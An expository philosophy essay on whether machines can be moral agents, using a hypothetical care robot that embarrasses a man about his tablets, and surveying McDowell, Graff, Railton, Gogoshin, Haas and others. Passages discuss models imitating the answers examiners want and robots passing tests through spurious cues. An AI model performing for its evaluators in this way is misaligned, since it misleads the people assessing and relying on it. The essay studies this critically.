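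Suppose engineers tested a robot in a thousand living rooms, with doctors, deaf uncles, inquisitive neighbours and men who laugh off their embarrassment, and it never humiliated anyone. Coeckelbergh would have less reason to call it dangerous, and Rodogno would have to explain how it drew the right inferences. Véliz could keep her conclusion, because moral zombies behave like us by definition. She would say that the robot had never acted for anyone's sake. Semler would say that it might have, if it had the right beliefs and desires. More tests would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what it means to act for a moral reason.

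Véliz thinks the question matters in practice because people who blame a machine may let its designers and owners escape responsibility. She points out that locking a robot in a cell would punish nobody. The danger is real, but a law could hold the manufacturer liable for the announcement whether or not the robot counted as a moral agent.

### Whether we should want moral agents unlike us

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler supposes that developers have built competent moral agents that feel nothing. She argues that we should still sometimes prefer a conscious agent to make a decision, because some decisions require more than moral agency. One might object that we would be indifferent between two equally good human doctors, and so should be indifferent here too.

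Semler's thesis compares two cases. A mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the queue because Mel needs to get home to a sick cat. A military commander has to decide whether to send Eleanor, a front-line soldier, on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks it is unimportant whether the mechanic is human, as long as Mel gets a fair hearing. It does seem to matter whether the commander is human, because the commander's decision is part of a relationship with Eleanor.

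She traces this to what a machine without consciousness would lack. It would have no felt emotions, so it would feel no guilt about breaking a promise, though it could recognise that it had done so and make amends. And if only conscious beings have moral status, as Semler assumes, people could not wrong the machine, even though it could wrong them. It would even have to sacrifice itself to spare someone a minor violation of his rights, unless other people's interests were also at stake.

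The care robot falls somewhere between these cases. Reminding someone about a tablet is a small service, like mending a car, but for a man who sees few people the robot may also be most of his company. He might want a carer who can feel embarrassed on his behalf, or he might equally prefer a machine for this task, because he would have one person fewer to be embarrassed in front of. Writing about today's AI systems, Semler says that people affected by a decision may be willing to let a machine make it, but that they should be the ones to choose, not whoever wants to delegate it. By that standard, the man, not the care company, should decide whether a robot may judge when to mention his tablets.

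## The view that moral sensitivity is a trained perception beyond rules

Suppose a good nurse brings the man his tablet at four o'clock, sees the visitor, and puts the tablet beside his cup without saying what it is for. She may feel no embarrassment on his behalf, and she probably doesn't consult a principle. If a colleague asks why she kept quiet, she will say that he had company. Several philosophers influenced by Aristotle think that moral competence consists largely in this kind of noticing. They regard it as an exercise of reason but deny that anyone could write it out as rules. If they are right, engineers can't make a robot morally competent just by programming better principles into it.

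### McDowell on kindness

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes kindness as his example. A kind person behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so for that reason rather than from blind instinct, as a lioness does when she defends her cubs. She must therefore be aware of the requirement on each occasion. McDowell calls this awareness a reliable sensitivity and compares it to perception. The nurse needn't think of herself as being kind, as long as keeping quiet strikes her as the thing to do.

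Sensitivity to feelings alone does not make a person kind in McDowell's sense. Sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, for example when a man owes his cleaner wages but hates to hear about money. Someone who cared only about sparing his feelings would not mention the debt. McDowell infers that nobody fully has one virtue without the others, and that the separate virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that many kind people are cowards, though he could reply that their kindness fails whenever it takes courage. If he is right, engineers cannot perfect a robot's tact on its own, because tact includes knowing when something else matters more.

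McDowell's virtuous person also doesn't weigh reasons as the robot with *w* at 10 does. Once the nurse has seen the visitor, a slightly better chance that the man will take his tablet gives her no reason at all to speak. In McDowell's terms, the humiliation silences that reason rather than merely outweighing it. She is still careful about medicine. McDowell says that whether courage requires facing a danger depends partly on the size of the danger compared with what is at stake. Similarly, if the tablet were for the man's heart and hours overdue, she would see a different situation and speak up.

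A decision theorist could represent all these choices by giving the heart tablet a higher value, but somebody would have to see that the tablet was urgent before choosing the number. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) defends silencing and argues that ordinary moral reasons don't need the support from pure practical reason that Kantians such as Korsgaard try to provide.

On this view, the robot that discounts the man's humiliation does not see what the nurse sees, because it does not perceive his feelings as a reason. McDowell holds that anyone who fully shares a virtuous person's view of a situation will act as that person does, and that if someone seems to share the view but acts otherwise, a contrary desire has clouded his view. This is less helpful for the robot that fails to follow through, because its speech module was faulty and no contrary desire clouded its view.

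### Why a rulebook would be incomplete

Uncodifiability is the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a morally competent agent would do in every case. McDowell thinks that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong. One reason people resist uncodifiability is that rationality requires consistency, and they assume that consistency requires a formula for what counts as doing the same thing again. Most of McDowell's argument is about this reason, and he uses an example from Wittgenstein to undermine the assumption.

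A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. The *n*th number in his series is 2*n* until *n* reaches 500, and 1000 + 4(*n* − 500) after that. His first 500 answers fit this formula as well as they fit the teacher's. Asking him beforehand what he was doing would not have helped, since he would have said that he was adding 2.

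McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that a normal pupil will write 1002 after 1000 because people share natural reactions, including a sense of what is similar to what. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, whose list of what people share also includes senses of humour and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Wittgenstein called this shared background "forms of life". McDowell objects to the idea that the pupil's grasp of the rule works like clockwork and guarantees the right continuation, because nothing she has written or said so far could show that she has this mechanism and not one that will diverge after 1000.

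So even in arithmetic, following a rule correctly depends on something that the rule doesn't contain. McDowell concludes that the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't make moral judgement arbitrary or irrational. This answers an objection to the view that ethics can't be codified, but it doesn't establish that view, since arithmetic also depends on shared reactions and people have codified it. Someone could also hold that a few principles apply everywhere and only their relative importance varies. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points out that W. D. Ross, who defended such a list of duties, had no strict rules for ranking them and relied on intuition instead. A robot with Ross's list would still need intuition to rank the duties.

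### What Wiggins, Hampshire and Nussbaum add

McDowell borrows the terms "concern" and "salient" from David Wiggins. The nurse's concerns include the man's health, which connects with the fact that the tablet is due, and his dignity, which connects with the fact that the visitor can hear. The fact that stands out to her as salient determines which concern she acts on. No ranking fixed in advance would settle this, because dignity shouldn't always come first.

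Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, also argues that deliberation covers more than means. A drug is a means to relieving pain, but some things are part of achieving an end rather than a means to it. If the nurse's end is to look after the man, she has to work out what that involves this afternoon, and not shaming him is part of the answer. Wiggins reads Aristotle as assigning this intellectual task to practical wisdom. Until the nurse has done this thinking, her aim is too vague to have a best means, which is a problem for Hume's followers if they describe her as finding the best means to an aim she already had.

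In *Public and Private Morality* (1978), Stuart Hampshire argued that any real situation, unlike a position in a game, has inexhaustibly many features beyond those a person happens to notice. A designer who can list everything relevant on a chessboard still cannot list everything that might matter in a living room.

Martha Nussbaum describes moral perception as the ability to discern the salient features of one's particular situation. According to Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, she thinks it picks up unanticipated features, features that matter only in context, and the value of particular people and relationships. She compares it to the judgment of a doctor whose textbooks don't determine how to interpret a new patient's unexpected symptoms. She also holds that values differ in kind and have no common measure, whereas *w* puts humiliation and missed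 tablets on a single scale. In *On the discernment of perception*, she contrasts Aristotle's practical wisdom with modern theories of choice that claim to be scientific.

Nussbaum thinks we perceive moral particulars before we arrive at principles. Hole presents her with a dilemma. If we perceive the value of a particular thing directly, it is unclear why this counts as knowledge, or how we could criticise someone who perceives things differently. If we perceive the thing as an instance of a principle, the principle comes first. Hole prefers the second option because a principle can become second nature. Someone on a strict diet, for example, just sees a doughnut as the wrong food. He adds that we need principles to know where to look, much as Herman's agents need rules of moral salience. Vaccarezza (2023) similarly thinks Nussbaum and other influential readers of Aristotle underestimated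 general principles.

Children seem to learn that stealing is wrong, not just that it would be wrong to take this flower today. McDowell can accept this, because a parent who says "stealing is wrong" relies on the child to understand it correctly and not to conclude that picking a dandelion by the road is theft. The general statement helps, but only someone who already sees roughly the right cases as similar can use it.

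### A form of rationality without a proof

McDowell calls a moral outlook a specific form of practical rationality, because it shapes what a person thinks she has reason to do. The nurse acts for a reason, and other people can change her mind by pointing something out. If a colleague complains that she should have announced the tablet, she can say "Don't you see? He had a guest," and describe how the man looked the last time this happened. Her description can't force the colleague to agree, as a proof would, but McDowell still counts it as an appeal to reason. On this view, moral sensitivity is part of substantive rationality, although better inference and planning would not produce it.

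A follower of Hume would divide the nurse's perception into a belief that the visitor can hear and a desire to spare the man. McDowell objects that a general wish to spare people embarrassment doesn't explain why she acts on it now, and not on her wish to see tablets taken on time. Her whole conception of how to live explains that, but nobody can specify this conception without referring to how she sees particular cases, so McDowell denies that it is separate from her perception. This reply is open to doubt, because a desire might be impossible to put into words and still be a desire. For example, many AI developers train language models with a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. Nobody can paraphrase the vast set of numbers that make up the reward model, yet it steers the training much as an aim would.

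McDowell also denies that anyone can demonstrate the rationality of virtue from outside it. Smith and Korsgaard wanted an argument that would move the coherent Caligula, who doesn't see suffering as a reason to stop. McDowell has none and thinks the demand is misguided, since even deductive arguments look compelling only to people who already take part in the practice of deductive reasoning. But people who disagree about torture still agree about arithmetic, so those who share Caligula's doubts may want more than this comparison.

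### Graff's argument about machines

Joris Graff drew on these four philosophers in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) to argue that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. To reach the right decisions in a wide range of situations, an agent needs moral sensitivity, an uncodified skill of recognising which features matter and how.
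2. Top-down systems apply fixed rules, which are too rigid for situations that are qualitatively unique.
3. Bottom-up systems learn from examples, and any set of examples fits many different generalisations.
4. People tend to generalise appropriately because they share a form of life. Machines don't share it, so they may generalise wrongly.
5. Since the main proposed designs are top-down or bottom-up, artificial moral agents are unlikely to be fully competent.

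This argument is about which decisions a machine would reach, whereas Duncan Purves and colleagues argue that a machine could not act for the right reasons.

Graff argues that engineers can fix each fault in a robot's rules once they know about it, but that there will always be another. Suppose they respond to the armchair case by programming the robot never to name a medicine's purpose when a third person can hear. The man's nurse then visits to check whether his incontinence tablets are working, and the robot refuses to tell her what he took at four o'clock. The engineers add an exception for health professionals, but when an off-duty nurse who lives next door comes round to play cards, the robot announces the tablet in front of her. They could limit the exception to nurses who are there to treat him, but that leaves unclear what the robot should do when his own nurse brings a trainee he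 has never met.

A bottom-up robot might instead learn from 500 recordings of good nurses giving reminders. In every recording with a visitor, the nurse speaks discreetly, and there is a second cup on the table because the visitor has been given tea. "Be discreet when a visitor can hear" and "be discreet when there is a second cup" fit the recordings equally well. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, whose answers were all correct up to 1000, a robot that learns to respond to the cup will match every recording, but it will embarrass the man when a guest declines tea.

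Engineers could correct this by adding recordings of visitors without cups. It would be harder to anticipate a subtler error, such as the robot learning to be discreet about tablets but then announcing to the room that the man's waterproof sheet is dry. A person would see at once that mentioning the sheet reveals the same secret. Graff would say this is because people who learn from examples of discretion already know what it is to have something to hide.

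A hybrid design might avoid some of these errors. For example, a learned policy could choose the wording while a fixed rule sent anything about health to a private screen. The rule would catch the tablet and perhaps the sheet, but it would also keep information from the nurse who asked for it. The argument against each design on its own doesn't show how well a combination could work.

Graff allows that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. Hampshire's contrast between public and private life helps explain why. He thought people in public office owe others more explicit reasons than friends or relatives usually do. A system that ranks applicants for public housing by published criteria should ignore most of what a sensitive person would notice about them. A care robot may belong to a public health service, but it works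 in the man's living room, where much more of what it detects could matter.

### Groff and Symons on practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished good character, which involves reliably appropriate reactions, from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant for the sake of argument that a machine could learn the equivalent of good character from a large set of praiseworthy decisions. They call this "nice teenager level" morality. They argue that a machine could go no further, because it can act only on rules or on probabilities derived from its examples, and wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule.

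In one of Groff and Symons's examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets a chance to see a band he has wanted to see all his life. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while an adult may think this one can be broken. If engineers train a machine both to keep promises and to respect important personal projects, Groff and Symons ask how it would determine which to put first. A third set of training examples might settle that, but they suggest that the verdicts in that set might need ranking in turn.

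A nice teenager would handle the armchair case well, since most teenagers know not to discuss someone's bladder in front of his friends. The case would be harder if the man had stopped taking his tablets and begged the robot not to worry his daughter, and she then rang to ask whether he was taking them.

The regress argument is not convincing. A single set of examples can include conflicts as well as easy cases, and a system can learn from them how the balance between considerations shifts, without a master rule. Groff and Symons also make a stronger claim, that practical wisdom is by definition a power whose exercise doesn't reduce to regular sequences, even probabilistic ones. But if human brains work by physical regularities, people would seem to lack wisdom too. Groff and Symons avoid this result by rejecting the view that nature consists of regular sequences, so their conclusion about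 machines depends on a disputed metaphysics.

### Railton on learning without rules

Railton agrees that explicit rules can only be rules of thumb, but he is much more hopeful about machines. He thinks people acquire ethical competence the way they acquire language, mostly through experience and with little explicit instruction. Infants learn to predict what other people will do, which requires them to model goals, beliefs and feelings that differ from their own. They use the same models to judge who is helpful or unfair. By age three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Elsewhere, Railton compares ethics with skills, which people also learn through experience and find hard to capture in rules.

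Railton's evidence about adults comes partly from asking his students about runaway trolleys. About 80% would pull a switch that diverts a trolley from five workers towards one, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic aversion to using muscular force. Railton therefore devised a case in which you beckon to a man from a distance, so that he steps in front of the trolley and his body stops it. Between 60% and 70% of students said you should not beckon, although it involves no force. In another case, you wave five workers off the track and a sixth person, seeing the gesture, steps onto it and dies. Between 70% and 90% approved of waving.

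The students' answers about trust followed the same pattern. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for pulling the switch or waving. Railton suggests that when people judge an action, they simulate the situation and ask what kind of person would do it. They can do this even when they cannot state a principle that separates the cases. These classroom polls are only suggestive, as he admits, but they give an example of a stable pattern of moral judgement for which philosophers have found no widely accepted rule.

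On this account, many of the abilities needed to respond to moral reasons are also useful for prediction and planning in general. Railton proposes that machines could learn by observing people for many hours and working alongside them. A care robot could spend months as an apprentice to a nurse, who would correct it the first time it mentioned the waterproof sheet. Railton doesn't think the robot would need human emotions, as long as it modelled other people's states well and gave their goals weight for their own sake. Learning to predict people doesn't guarantee that it would give their goals this weight, since it could predict the man's humiliation perfectly with *w* at zero. Railton hopes that machines would learn to do so by cooperating with people, but a robot may learn less from a man who can offer it little in return than from a colleague.

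### Uncodifiable does not mean unlearnable

McDowell maintains that people can learn things that nobody can codify. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some explanation of why each was the thing to do, and goes on to new cases. He thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil did this by guessing a universal formula from so little teaching.

A trained neural network is in one sense a finite set of rules, since its program and stored numbers determine how it responds to each input. McDowell could keep his view even if such a network judged situations as well as the nurse does. He denies that her outlook amounts to principles that someone could state and apply mechanically, and billions of stored numbers are not principles of that kind. He also allows that we might have good physiological grounds for expecting a person not to go astray like Wittgenstein's pupil, which leaves open that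 a mechanism could produce the nurse's judgements. Uncodifiability therefore counts against top-down design but doesn't rule out bottom-up design, so Graff's case against machines that learn has to rest on his claim about forms of life.

That claim is plausible for a robot that has learned only from 500 recordings. But developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including complaints about tactless nurses, jokes about bladders and letters to advice columns. A model that predicts such text well has to learn many of the similarities that people find natural, and it may well connect the waterproof sheet with the tablet. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that detected broad moral categories in the internal activity of language models. On this basis, it suggests that models can form moral abstractions from text without explicit moral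 training.

Reading about a form of life is still different from taking part in one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accounts of human moral judgement usually include bodily experience and participation in shared practices as well as inference. A language model has no such experience of, for example, needing help to use the toilet. McDowell allows that someone can understand a way of thinking from the inside without sharing it, if it is close enough to her own, but he doesn't explain how close is enough. For Graff's argument, it would be enough if the model sorted new cases roughly as people do. Researchers can test this, and they have found so far that the values models express can be very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

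People also don't all share the same form of life. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* warns that training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The man in the armchair may have grown up in another place or time, and he might mind a machine calling him by his first name in front of a guest more than he minds the tablet.

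Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, criticises Graff and others for overemphasising inner capacities such as understanding and principled deliberation. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates a human moral agent's. He proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction. As a reply to Graff, this partly misses the point, because a robot that relies on the second cup goes wrong in its behaviour. It would fail Brophy's test of sensitivity to context if an examiner thought to remove the cup, but an examiner might easily not think to, because the cup is obviously irrelevant to anyone who shares our form of life.

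## The view that reliable moral conduct is enough

Brophy's criteria concern a language model's behaviour and leave aside what it understands. Other philosophers have defended the same policy for artificial agents in general. They hold that if we can rely on a robot never to shame the man in front of his guests, we have no good reason to ask for more, whatever goes on inside it.

### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

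In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out to describe moral agents without mentioning free will, emotions or mental states. They proposed three criteria for being an agent, and a care robot could meet all three.

- Interactivity is changing state in response to a stimulus, as when the robot sees the man fall asleep and postpones a reminder.
- Autonomy is being able to change state without a stimulus, as when the robot's internal clock starts a reminder.
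- Adaptability is being able to change the rules by which one changes state, as when the robot learns that he ignores reminders during the news and starts giving them earlier.

On this view, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm. To judge its conduct, we choose something observable and set a threshold for it. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and bad if any action violates it. For a care robot, we might count the private facts it reveals to visitors and set the threshold at zero. The robot in the armchair case is then a moral agent, but a bad one.

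Whether something meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to track. The man's daughter, who watches the robot for a month, sees it learn. An engineer who reads its code sees a fixed program updating a table of numbers, so at that level the robot isn't adaptable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between people and computers. It also discusses whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The method alone doesn't excuse designers, because an engineer who can read the code can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the daughter sees only the robot's behavior.

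The three criteria for moral agency are easy to meet. A thermostat that learns when a man is usually at home meets them, and it could let him freeze. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility to avoid the absurd conclusion that we should blame the thermostat. An accountable agent is a source of good or harm that people can repair, disconnect or delete, but an agent must also be responsible to deserve praise or blame. The distinction is coherent, but it leaves open whether a robot could ever be responsible in the way a nurse is.

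### Gogoshin on what praise and blame require

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that a robot could be responsible if it reliably followed moral norms. She starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as resentment, gratitude, praise and blame. Gogoshin thinks these practices require only that people are sensitive to approval and disapproval and can reliably behave as the norms demand, whereas Fischer and Ravizza thought a responsible agent must be able to recognise some moral reasons.

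Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if nobody had resented it, so the resentment isn't the moral reason against it. The resentment adds a non-moral reason, that breaking promises has unpleasant consequences. Gogoshin infers that blame directly shapes what people do, but not how well they respond to moral reasons. Blame may even distract them from those reasons.

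Conditioned behaviour also outlasts the rewards and punishments that produced it. A nurse whose supervisor once told her off for naming a patient's medicine may still lower her voice whenever there is a visitor. She could be doing this for the patient's sake or because the telling-off still stings. Neither the patient nor the supervisor can tell which, and they probably won't ask, since people seldom demand reasons for good behaviour. If they did, her answer might be a rationalisation.

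Gogoshin argues that if our practices check only conduct in people, a robot with reliable conduct meets the same standard. It doesn't need to feel hurt by disapproval, because it is designed to comply. Gogoshin relies on Strawson's minimal conception of morality as observing rules without which no society could exist. Acting directly for moral reasons belongs to a higher level, moral autonomy, which Gogoshin values but does not consider a realistic or desirable goal for robots.

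Motives seem to matter more in our practices than this argument implies. If the nurse tells a visitor what the tablet is for, the man will resent it more if he learns that she did it for a laugh. His resentment may vanish if he learns that she mistook the visitor for his doctor. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after wrongdoing, but thinks this mostly affects punishment rather than the initial reaction. That may be true of the first few seconds, but resentment often lasts for years and can change as people learn about motives.

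Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. On this view, a nurse who humiliates patients every day would be less responsible than one who does it once. But people blame the habitual offender more, which is a problem for an argument whose evidence is our practices.

Conformity is also only as good as the norms. If the staff of a nursing home habitually discuss residents' bladders in front of visitors, a robot that reliably follows local norms will do so too. Gogoshin hopes that people will challenge unjust rules, but this requires moral autonomy, which these robots would not have.

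Gogoshin gives more attention to the objection that blaming a robot is pointless. A robot cannot feel guilty, so a person who blames it may get no satisfaction, and people may blame a scapegoat instead. Gogoshin replies that being responsible is different from being someone whom it makes sense to blame. Some people, including some with addictions or mental disorders, also can't give their victims what the victims want. Institutions could help to make amends on behalf of these people, and of robots too. In the armchair case, the care company might apologise to the man and change the robot's settings. Gogoshin admits that the problem could still be serious if society had not first agreed on what robots should do.

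### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reject the idea that conduct is enough in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). One of their arguments is close to Graff's. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), they hold that if morality cannot be codified, acting well requires moral judgement, which they think machines cannot exercise.

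Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. On one common theory, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and on another it requires taking some fact to count in favour of the action. They think machines can't meet either requirement. They are mainly concerned with weapons, and they imagine a racist soldier who enlists because a just war will let him kill people he hates, but who attacks only legitimate targets. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and Purves and colleagues think we should have a similar objection to deploying autonomous weapons.

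The comparison between the soldier and the weapon is imperfect because the soldier has a vicious motive and the weapon has none. A soldier who was completely indifferent to the people he killed would be a closer match. We might be uneasy about him too, but perhaps because we doubt he would follow the rules when nobody was watching. Gogoshin replies to the demand for right reasons that responsible agency depends on behaviour, not mental content. This clarifies the disagreement but won't persuade anyone who thinks that reasons matter.

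Whether a carer acts for the right reasons may not matter to the man in the armchair. Suppose one nurse keeps quiet about his tablet for his sake, and another does so because she fears he will complain. His afternoon goes equally well with either. If he found out about the second nurse's motive, he might be hurt, because he had thought she cared about him. A robot could disappoint him in this way only if he had thought it cared about him.

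He has another reason to care about the nurses' motives, even if he wants only their silence, because motives help him predict whether they will keep silent. The nurse who fears complaints may become less discreet when he is too ill to make them.

### Haas and colleagues on performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 for testing moral competence, and prediction was central to their case. They define *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they wrote that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This claim is more cautious, and easier to defend, than the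 claim that only a competent system can behave well in new cases.

Haas and colleagues describe three challenges in testing language models for competence, one of which they call the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains it, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. Its training data probably included the standard test questions and people's discussions of them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose new questions designed to detect when a model is only predicting the answer the examiner wants. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

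They also want examiners to ask the same question in different words and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format required choosing from a list or replying briefly in their own words.

Another challenge, moral multidimensionality, is that what matters morally depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest changing both relevant and irrelevant details of the same question to see whether the model's answer depends only on the relevant ones.

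The remaining challenge is pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Better questions alone won't solve this, because people first have to decide which answers are acceptable in each context. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative.

The robot that learned to be discreet whenever there was a second cup on the table shows why good performance in tests can be a poor guide to later conduct. Suppose it gets through 1,000 test visits without a mistake. If future visits are like the tested ones, we can be 95% confident that it will fail on fewer than about 0.3% of them. But if every visitor in the test accepted tea, and 5% of visitors to real homes decline it, the robot will fail on about 5% of real visits because there will be no second cup to prompt its discretion.

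Someone who thinks conduct is enough can reply that the engineers tested the wrong visits. If the test had matched real homes, about 50 of the 1,000 visitors would have declined tea, and the engineers would have seen the robot fail. This is a good reply when engineers know what real visits will be like. When they don't, it helps to find out what the robot's discretion depends on, for example by taking away the cup and leaving everything else as it was. Ten yes-or-no details can be combined in 1,024 ways, but changing them one at a time from a single starting scene takes only 11 trials. But if the television is off in that scene, the trials will miss a robot that relies on the cup only when the television is on.

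The tests that Haas and colleagues propose are still tests of behaviour, because the examiner observes how the model's answers change. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on verdicts and neglecting the reasoning behind them. But a model's stated reasoning is also an output, and the model could produce it by imitation. Gogoshin could therefore welcome every one of Haas and colleagues' tests as a better way to measure reliable conduct.

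### Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen describes a hypothetical machine that behaves much as people do but borrows all its moral judgements. Its designers compile a database of human moral decisions from hundreds of years, each with a detailed record of its circumstances. The machine examines its own situation, finds a past one that is the same in every relevant respect, and does exactly what the person did. In the man's living room, it might find a record of a nurse whose patient had a guest and, as she did, put the tablet beside the man's cup without speaking.

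Copying different people can make the machine erratic. If it had to negotiate with a hostage-taker, it might copy a cautious negotiator until the hostage-taker refused to surrender, then copy an aggressive one and storm the building. It also repeats people's mistakes. Gudmunsen replies that its decisions would be about as good as those of the average person, whom we regard as adequately responsive to moral reasons. He argues that the machine is responsive to them too, because moral reasons depend on the empirical facts of a situation. A machine that responds to the right facts therefore responds to the reasons, even if it can't identify or understand them. Its program contains no moral principles, which is Gudmunsen's answer to the argument from uncodifiability.

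Suppose the designers keep only the good decisions, so that the machine's conduct is right and not merely average. Gudmunsen would still deny that it is a moral agent, because it always defers to someone else's moral judgement. He discusses an example from Alison Hills, in which Eleanor enjoys eating meat until a trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong. She believes her friend without thinking further.

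Many philosophers think something is wrong with this, but they disagree about what. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, so she might not realise that the same goes for chicken. Gudmunsen thinks the machine avoids this problem because it responds adequately to the reasons in each case. Sarah McGrath points out how hard it is to tell who has better moral judgement than oneself. But the machine has no moral judgement of its own, so it is as sensible for it to rely on people as for a blind person to rely on directions. Andreas Mogensen thinks the problem is that beliefs like Eleanor's don't express who she really is. Gudmunsen thinks a version of this does apply to the machine, because its actions don't come from any values of its own, so it isn't autonomous and can't be responsible. He suspects that the same may be true of many systems that learn from human feedback.

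The machine may need more moral sensitivity than the word "copying" suggests. No two situations are identical, so it has to disregard some differences. If it disregards who else is in the room, it may copy a nurse who spoke aloud to a man who was alone. If it requires even the colour of the visitor's coat to match, it may find nothing to copy. Gudmunsen proposes calibrating the matching until most people agree that it takes account of every morally relevant difference. But working out which differences are morally relevant is the task that the care robot failed at. By Kilov and colleagues' definition, a machine that matches situations this well is morally sensitive, although its designers may deserve the credit. If its conduct is right even in unfamiliar cases, it lacks only values of its own, and perhaps an understanding of why the man would mind.

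### Two robots that behave alike

Suppose a care company offers the man two robots that would behave identically in every situation. One keeps quiet about his tablets because an announcement would humiliate him, and the other because a nurse once kept quiet. If he wouldn't pay more for the first robot, he values competence only as a sign of how a robot will behave. He can still disagree with Haas and colleagues about how much testing is enough, or whether examiners should also inspect a model's internal workings, but these disagreements are about evidence, and better studies could settle them. Gogoshin and Haas therefore agree more than they appear to, at least on whether a system is safe to use.

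A man who would pay more for a carer that acts for his sake thinks this motive has value in itself. Purves and colleagues hold a similar view about machines that kill. No record of good conduct could refute their view, because they object even to a machine that behaves perfectly. However, people who define competence by an agent's pattern of responses may deny that the two robots differ in competence, since each would change its behaviour in the same circumstances.

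No company could prove that its robots would behave identically in every possible situation. A real buyer has only a limited set of test results, so even if he cares only about conduct, he should want to know whether the robot is responding to the visitor or to the cup.

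## Whether reasoning and moral response come apart in people

Some people seem to reason well and yet be blind to moral reasons, so philosophers who ask whether an agent could be like this don't have to rely on imaginary robots. If even one person really is like this, rational competence is not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

It is hard to be sure that anyone reasons well but lacks a moral response. The person's reasoning has to be intact, including the ability to plan, which intelligence tests barely measure. The moral response has to be missing, but that could mean that the person doesn't recognise wrongs, recognises them without caring, or cares and acts badly anyway. Even a perfect case would show only that theoretical and instrumental rationality are not enough to produce a moral response.

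### Blair's study and the retest

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotions, manipulativeness and lack of remorse. Researchers often assess it with psychologist Robert Hare's 20-item checklist. Psychopaths don't have delusions, and many score normally on intelligence tests, so they look like human versions of the robot with *w* at zero.

The best-known test of their moral understanding comes from research on children. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children whether acts such as hitting a classmate or talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. Psychologists call acts like hitting moral transgressions and acts like talking in class conventional ones.

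In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this task to 10 psychopathic offenders and 10 other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths responded in the same way to both kinds of transgression. They treated talking in class like hitting, and tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*).

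Blair suspected that the psychopaths wanted to be released and were showing that they had learned the rules. He still thought they lacked the usual response to other people's distress. On his account, most children find another child's distress upsetting and so come to see hitting as wrong in itself. A child who doesn't feel this learns only that hitting is forbidden, like talking in class.

Psychopaths trying to make a good impression could do so easily in the earlier task by calling every act morally wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, prevented this with a forced choice. Participants had to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so anyone who called them all moral would make mistakes. Among 109 offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, though IQ and some components of psychopathy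 helped explain it. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

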